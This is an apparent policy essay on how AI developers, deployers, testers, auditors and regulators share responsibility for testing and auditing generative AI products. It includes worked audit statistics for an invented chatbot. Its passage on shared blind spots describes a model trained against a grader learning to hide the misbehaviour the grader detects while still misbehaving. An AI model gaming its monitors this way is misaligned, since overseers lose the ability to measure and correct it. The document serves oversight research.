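Kim and colleagues use a responsibility matrix, a table with roles on one side and the stages of a project on the other. Each cell is meant to show a role's level of responsibility at that stage. They left the cells empty in the published version because the right levels depend on the system. The roles are mostly jobs within one organisation, but a generative product often involves several organisations. Some of the experts they interviewed wanted an extra role for companies that build on someone else's model.

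The matrix below assigns the six steps to organisations. "Answers for" means that this party takes the blame if nobody does the work.

| Step | Developer | Deployer | Outside tester | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State claims | Answers for claims about the model | Answers for claims about the product | Advises | Reads them | Sets any compulsory claims |
| Test | Answers for model tests | Answers for product tests | Repeats decisive tests | Reads the results | Receives results the law requires |
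| Release | Answers for releasing the model | Answers for launching the product | Records any objection | No part | Intervenes where the law allows |
| Monitor | Looks for faults across products | Answers for monitoring the product | No part | Learns of alarms | Receives serious incident reports |
| Audit use | Supplies test records | Supplies usage records | Explains its tests | Answers for the audit | Receives the full report |
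| Respond and retest | Answers for changes to the model | Answers for changes to the product | Repeats failed tests | Confirms the correction | Enforces deadlines |

The outside tester and the auditor should be different organisations, or the auditor will be reviewing its own work. A company that is both developer and deployer should still name a separate person for each role. If the developer and deployer are different companies, their contract should require the deployer to send findings to the developer with enough detail to reproduce them, and require the developer to reply.

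A deployer can do a lot of testing itself. At the bank Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues ran batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But the bank used invented results for any tool that could change an account, so it could not test delays or side effects in the real systems. The researchers also warn that simulated records must use the same formats and identifiers as live ones, or staff will lose the time they saved because they have to match the records up.

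The matrix has no column for users and other affected people, though they should help choose the claims. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on the housing tool and a private company's tool for labelling business documents. One of the tools failed because its developers had not properly consulted the intended users. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

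Those trials also support recording decisions early. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and some interviewees struggled to remember old decisions. But the trials are limited evidence for the framework. The company had already retired the document tool, and the researchers did not collect either system's data, performance figures or documentation, so their method for grading outcomes remains largely untested. One expert also thought the framework was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any former employer volunteering for an outside review.

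Making the process compulsory would end the reliance on volunteers, but many places have no regulator with that power. An industry body might fill part of this role. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body could set common measures and keep the records, but it would need an auditor from outside the industry if developers controlled its budget and appointments.

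### The shared record

Testers and auditors need to share one record for each claim and add to it over time. Existing documents contain parts of this record. System cards, which developers publish with their models, contain test results, and safety cases set out how the evidence supports a conclusion. Neither normally follows a claim through to a later audit of the product.

Two reporting standards supply much of the missing detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty of the result, and any comparison between an automated grader and human graders. It should also describe what evidence would disprove the conclusion and whether the developer registered this beforehand.

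Some of STREAM's criteria apply directly to the GPT-4o case, including how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether they disagreed about them. If OpenAI had recorded its testers' unease in this way, the people approving the launch would at least have had to respond to it. STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough report can still describe a poor test.

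*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template covers who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also covers what would make the result no longer valid, such as extensive retraining, a changed component, or use in a new setting. Each of these would be a good trigger for a retest.

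Published reports have been weak on these points. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for describing their access and 0.15 for describing the integrity of the process, including payment and conflicts of interest. None explained when its results would become obsolete. Some evaluators have since begun to report their working conditions in more detail, so recent reports may score higher.

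The shared record needs nine fields. The entries on the right are for an invented chatbot whose developer also runs the product.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that evidence could disprove | At most 8 in 100,000 conversations encourage a user to stop prescribed medicine |
| Version | The model's digital fingerprint, plus the product's instructions, filters, tools and memory settings | Model 3, product version 41 |
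| Measure | Frozen grader instructions, sampling method and known error rates | Grader 7, which catches 90% of cases; people check every flag |
| Result | Counts, sample size, rate and interval | 9 confirmed cases in 200,000 simulated conversations; forecast of 5 per 100,000 |
| Limits | Missing users or features, reviewers' access and funding, disagreements | Memory switched off; no temporary chats |
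| Owner | The person who has to act | Head of model behaviour |
| Trigger | Changes or results that require a retest | New model, new memory feature, or an estimated rate above 8 |
| Finding | The auditor's conclusion and evidence | 36 confirmed cases in 400,000 real conversations |
| Response | A dated action or a reasoned refusal, followed by any retest result | Due within 30 days |

The auditor would still write a separate report. Kim and colleagues' template for this report lists the system and date, the people interviewed, the documents reviewed, the auditor's opinion and the recommended improvements. It has a separate rating for inadequate access, so readers can tell a system that failed from one the auditor could not assess. BDO's "negative" opinion on X blurred this distinction.

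The template's rules for the overall rating need to change. If the auditor has inadequate access at one stage, the whole system is rated "inadequate access", even if the auditor found a serious failure at another stage. A company that expected to fail could withhold a document to get this rating instead. The front page of an audit report should therefore give both the worst failure and the most important gap in access. The rules are otherwise strict, since the lowest grade in any of the 41 subcategories prevents a system from getting either of the two best overall ratings.

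Some details, such as test questions about pathogens, should stay secret. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body and publishing that body's statement about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) took this approach when applying STREAM to published reports, counting a criterion as met if an outsider had vouched for details that the developer withheld for security. This arrangement would also work for most fields of the shared record.

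### An audit that finds twice the forecast rate

In the invented example, the developer forecasts 5 cases per 100,000 conversations and launches the chatbot. The auditor then runs the frozen grader on 400,000 real conversations drawn at random, and the grader flags 60. People read all 60 and confirm 36, so the other 24 are false alarms.

The grader catches only 90% of true cases, so the auditor divides by 0.9 to allow for those it missed:

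estimated rate = 36 / (0.9 × 400,000) = 10 per 100,000

The auditor has to compare this rate with a forecast calculated in the same way. The developer's forecast also came from confirmed cases, corrected for the same 90%: 9 / (0.9 × 200,000) = 5 per 100,000. If the auditor used the raw flags, the rate would appear to be 15 per 100,000, three times the forecast instead of twice.

Chance affects the number of cases in any sample. For a count of rare, independent events, a quick 95% interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root:

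36 ± 1.96 × √36 ≈ 24 to 48 cases

This is a rate of 6.7 to 13.3 per 100,000. A more exact calculation gives 7.0 to 13.8, so the real rate is very probably above 5.

That does not prove the forecasting method is bad, because the forecast was based on only nine cases and its interval runs from 2.3 to 9.5 per 100,000. Given both samples, the rate in use could be anywhere from about the same as the simulated rate to four times as high. A company that publishes "5 per 100,000" without an interval will appear to have made a precise prediction.

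The claimed limit of 8 lies inside the auditor's interval. If the true rate were exactly 8, an audit of this size would still find 36 or more confirmed cases about 11% of the time. The developer should decide before release how to handle such a result. One sensible rule is to require a retest when the estimate passes 8 and a rollback when the whole interval lies above 8. Under this rule, the developer has to retest but may keep the product running. At the same observed rate, the auditor would need about a million conversations to put the whole interval above the limit. For a more serious harm, the developer should choose a stricter rule and act on the estimate alone.

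The forecast used conversations with memory switched off, so the developer first tests the effect of memory by replaying 400,000 recent conversations, once with memory and once without. If it confirms 38 cases with memory and 17 without, memory is probably a large part of the cause. The developer can then change how memory works, repeat the test, and ask the auditor to check the next sample of real use.

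The interval assumes that conversations are independent, but one distressed user may have the same conversation many times. If the 36 cases came from nine users with four each, the interval should be about twice as wide. The auditor should therefore count users as well as conversations.

The grader's 90% catch rate is also hard to check. At that rate, about four true cases remain among the 399,940 conversations it did not flag, and people reading 10,000 of those at random would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any. The auditor therefore has to test the grader on known failures, but real ones may be subtler. If the grader catches only 60% of cases, the true failure rate is 15 per 100,000 conversations.

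If the grader found no cases in *n* conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be about 3/*n*, as in the mental-health audit. This limit is the rate *p* at which the chance of finding no cases, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 400,000 conversations, the limit is 0.75 per 100,000, or 0.83 if the grader misses a tenth of cases.

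An open search for unlisted problems gives a much weaker guarantee, because nobody has written a grader for them. Williams and colleagues assumed their search would reliably find only problems that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new problems. Under those assumptions, the limit is about 20/*n*, or 5 per 100,000 in the invented audit. A new problem that occurred in 2 of every 100,000 conversations would probably appear fewer than ten times, so the search could easily miss it.

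### Blind spots that testers and auditors share

If the auditor uses the developer's grader, both will miss the same cases. Two graders that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if they failed on the same conversations. The auditor needs the developer's measure to compare results over time, but it should also add its own private measure, preferably with a grader from another company, and have people read the conversations on which the two measures disagree.

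Training can also make a measure unreliable. If a developer rewards a model for passing a grader, the model may learn to avoid the misbehaviour the grader detects while still misbehaving in other ways. The measured rate of misbehaviour would then fall in both the test and the audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises reviewers of a company's internal incidents to consider whether training has suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Keeping the auditor's private measure out of training would reduce this risk.

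Complaints help too, because they do not depend on anyone's grader. The people who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 about ChatGPT's revelations described a problem that none of OpenAI's tests covered. The auditor should read a sample of these complaints before starting the open search.

### Privacy and independence

Audits of use can expose very private conversations. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out a related conflict between keeping models secret and giving evaluators enough access to judge a system and its context. A grader running on the company's own computers would ease both problems. In the invented audit, people would read 60 conversations instead of 400,000, and only totals would have to leave the company.

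But the auditor would have to confirm that the company ran the right grader on a fair sample. It could choose the random numbers used to select conversations, and it could plant known failures to see whether the grader finds them. Removing names does not always hide who is speaking, so auditors who read flagged conversations would also need strict confidentiality rules. The record should state how many users refuse any reuse of their conversations, because the measured rate may not apply to them.

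Working from a shared record might also draw auditors too close to the company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science. Arrangements vary widely. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one in which Google DeepMind paid outside testers, who handed over their analyses and raw data. The company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

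Outside testers and auditors should write their own entries in the shared record, because a tester who finds a fault but does not write the report has little control over what readers learn. The company should be able to reply to an entry but not edit it. Each party should keep a copy so that nobody can quietly delete a finding. The parties can share facts about versions and measures without agreeing on what the results mean.

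### Open-weight models

These steps assume that someone can see how people use the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer may have no logs to audit and cannot recall the copies. McCaslin and colleagues consider good reporting especially important for these models because release is often irreversible.

There is little public evidence of safety testing from China's leading developers, several of which release open-weight models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine companies since 2021 and could match only 31 to a published safety result. Only nine models had such a result at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the count was not limited to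 open-weight models.

The developer of an open-weight model has to do more before release. It should test the model with its safeguards removed, and again after retraining that a determined user could afford. It could also offer the model through an API for some months before publishing the weights, which would allow one round of monitoring and auditing while the model can still be withdrawn. API customers may differ from the people who later run the model themselves, but their conversations would still provide some useful evidence.

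After release, each company that builds a product on the model can keep records and commission an audit of that product. Each audit would cover only that product's users, and even combined, the audits could not give a misbehaviour rate for the model as a whole because they would leave out private use. The developer should therefore not claim a rate for all users, but it can make claims about what the model does under stated tests, including after retraining.

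Open weights do make those claims easier to check. Any competent outsider can run the same test on the same model without asking permission, even years later. Outsiders can also use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, to estimate how the model would respond to ordinary users, though WildChat is old and contains little work by agents. A shared public record, indexed by the model's digital fingerprint, would let deployers see known faults before choosing a model. If a tester later found a dangerous ability, hosting companies could restrict the model on their own services, but they could not restrict copies on private computers.

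### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even a well-recorded finding achieves little if the company ignores it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard.

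The researchers classified 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those risks (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on quietly, because a response counted only if the company described a specific step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Staying quiet may be justified if an announcement would help attackers, but not if the company just wants to avoid admitting a mistake.

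The response field in the shared record would make these cases easier to tell apart. The company would have a month to reply, as OpenAI will after its DSA audit, and could refuse a recommendation if it gave reasons. An outside tester could confirm a secret fix without publishing the details. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal rules on access, response, correction and follow-up would make companies act more consistently.

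Outside testers could start on the backlog without new rules. They could take the tests behind the 154 findings and rerun them on each company's current models, at least where they still have access to them. If a fault no longer appears, the company may have fixed it without announcing it. If the fault is still there, the tester can ask the company for an explanation and publish the reply.
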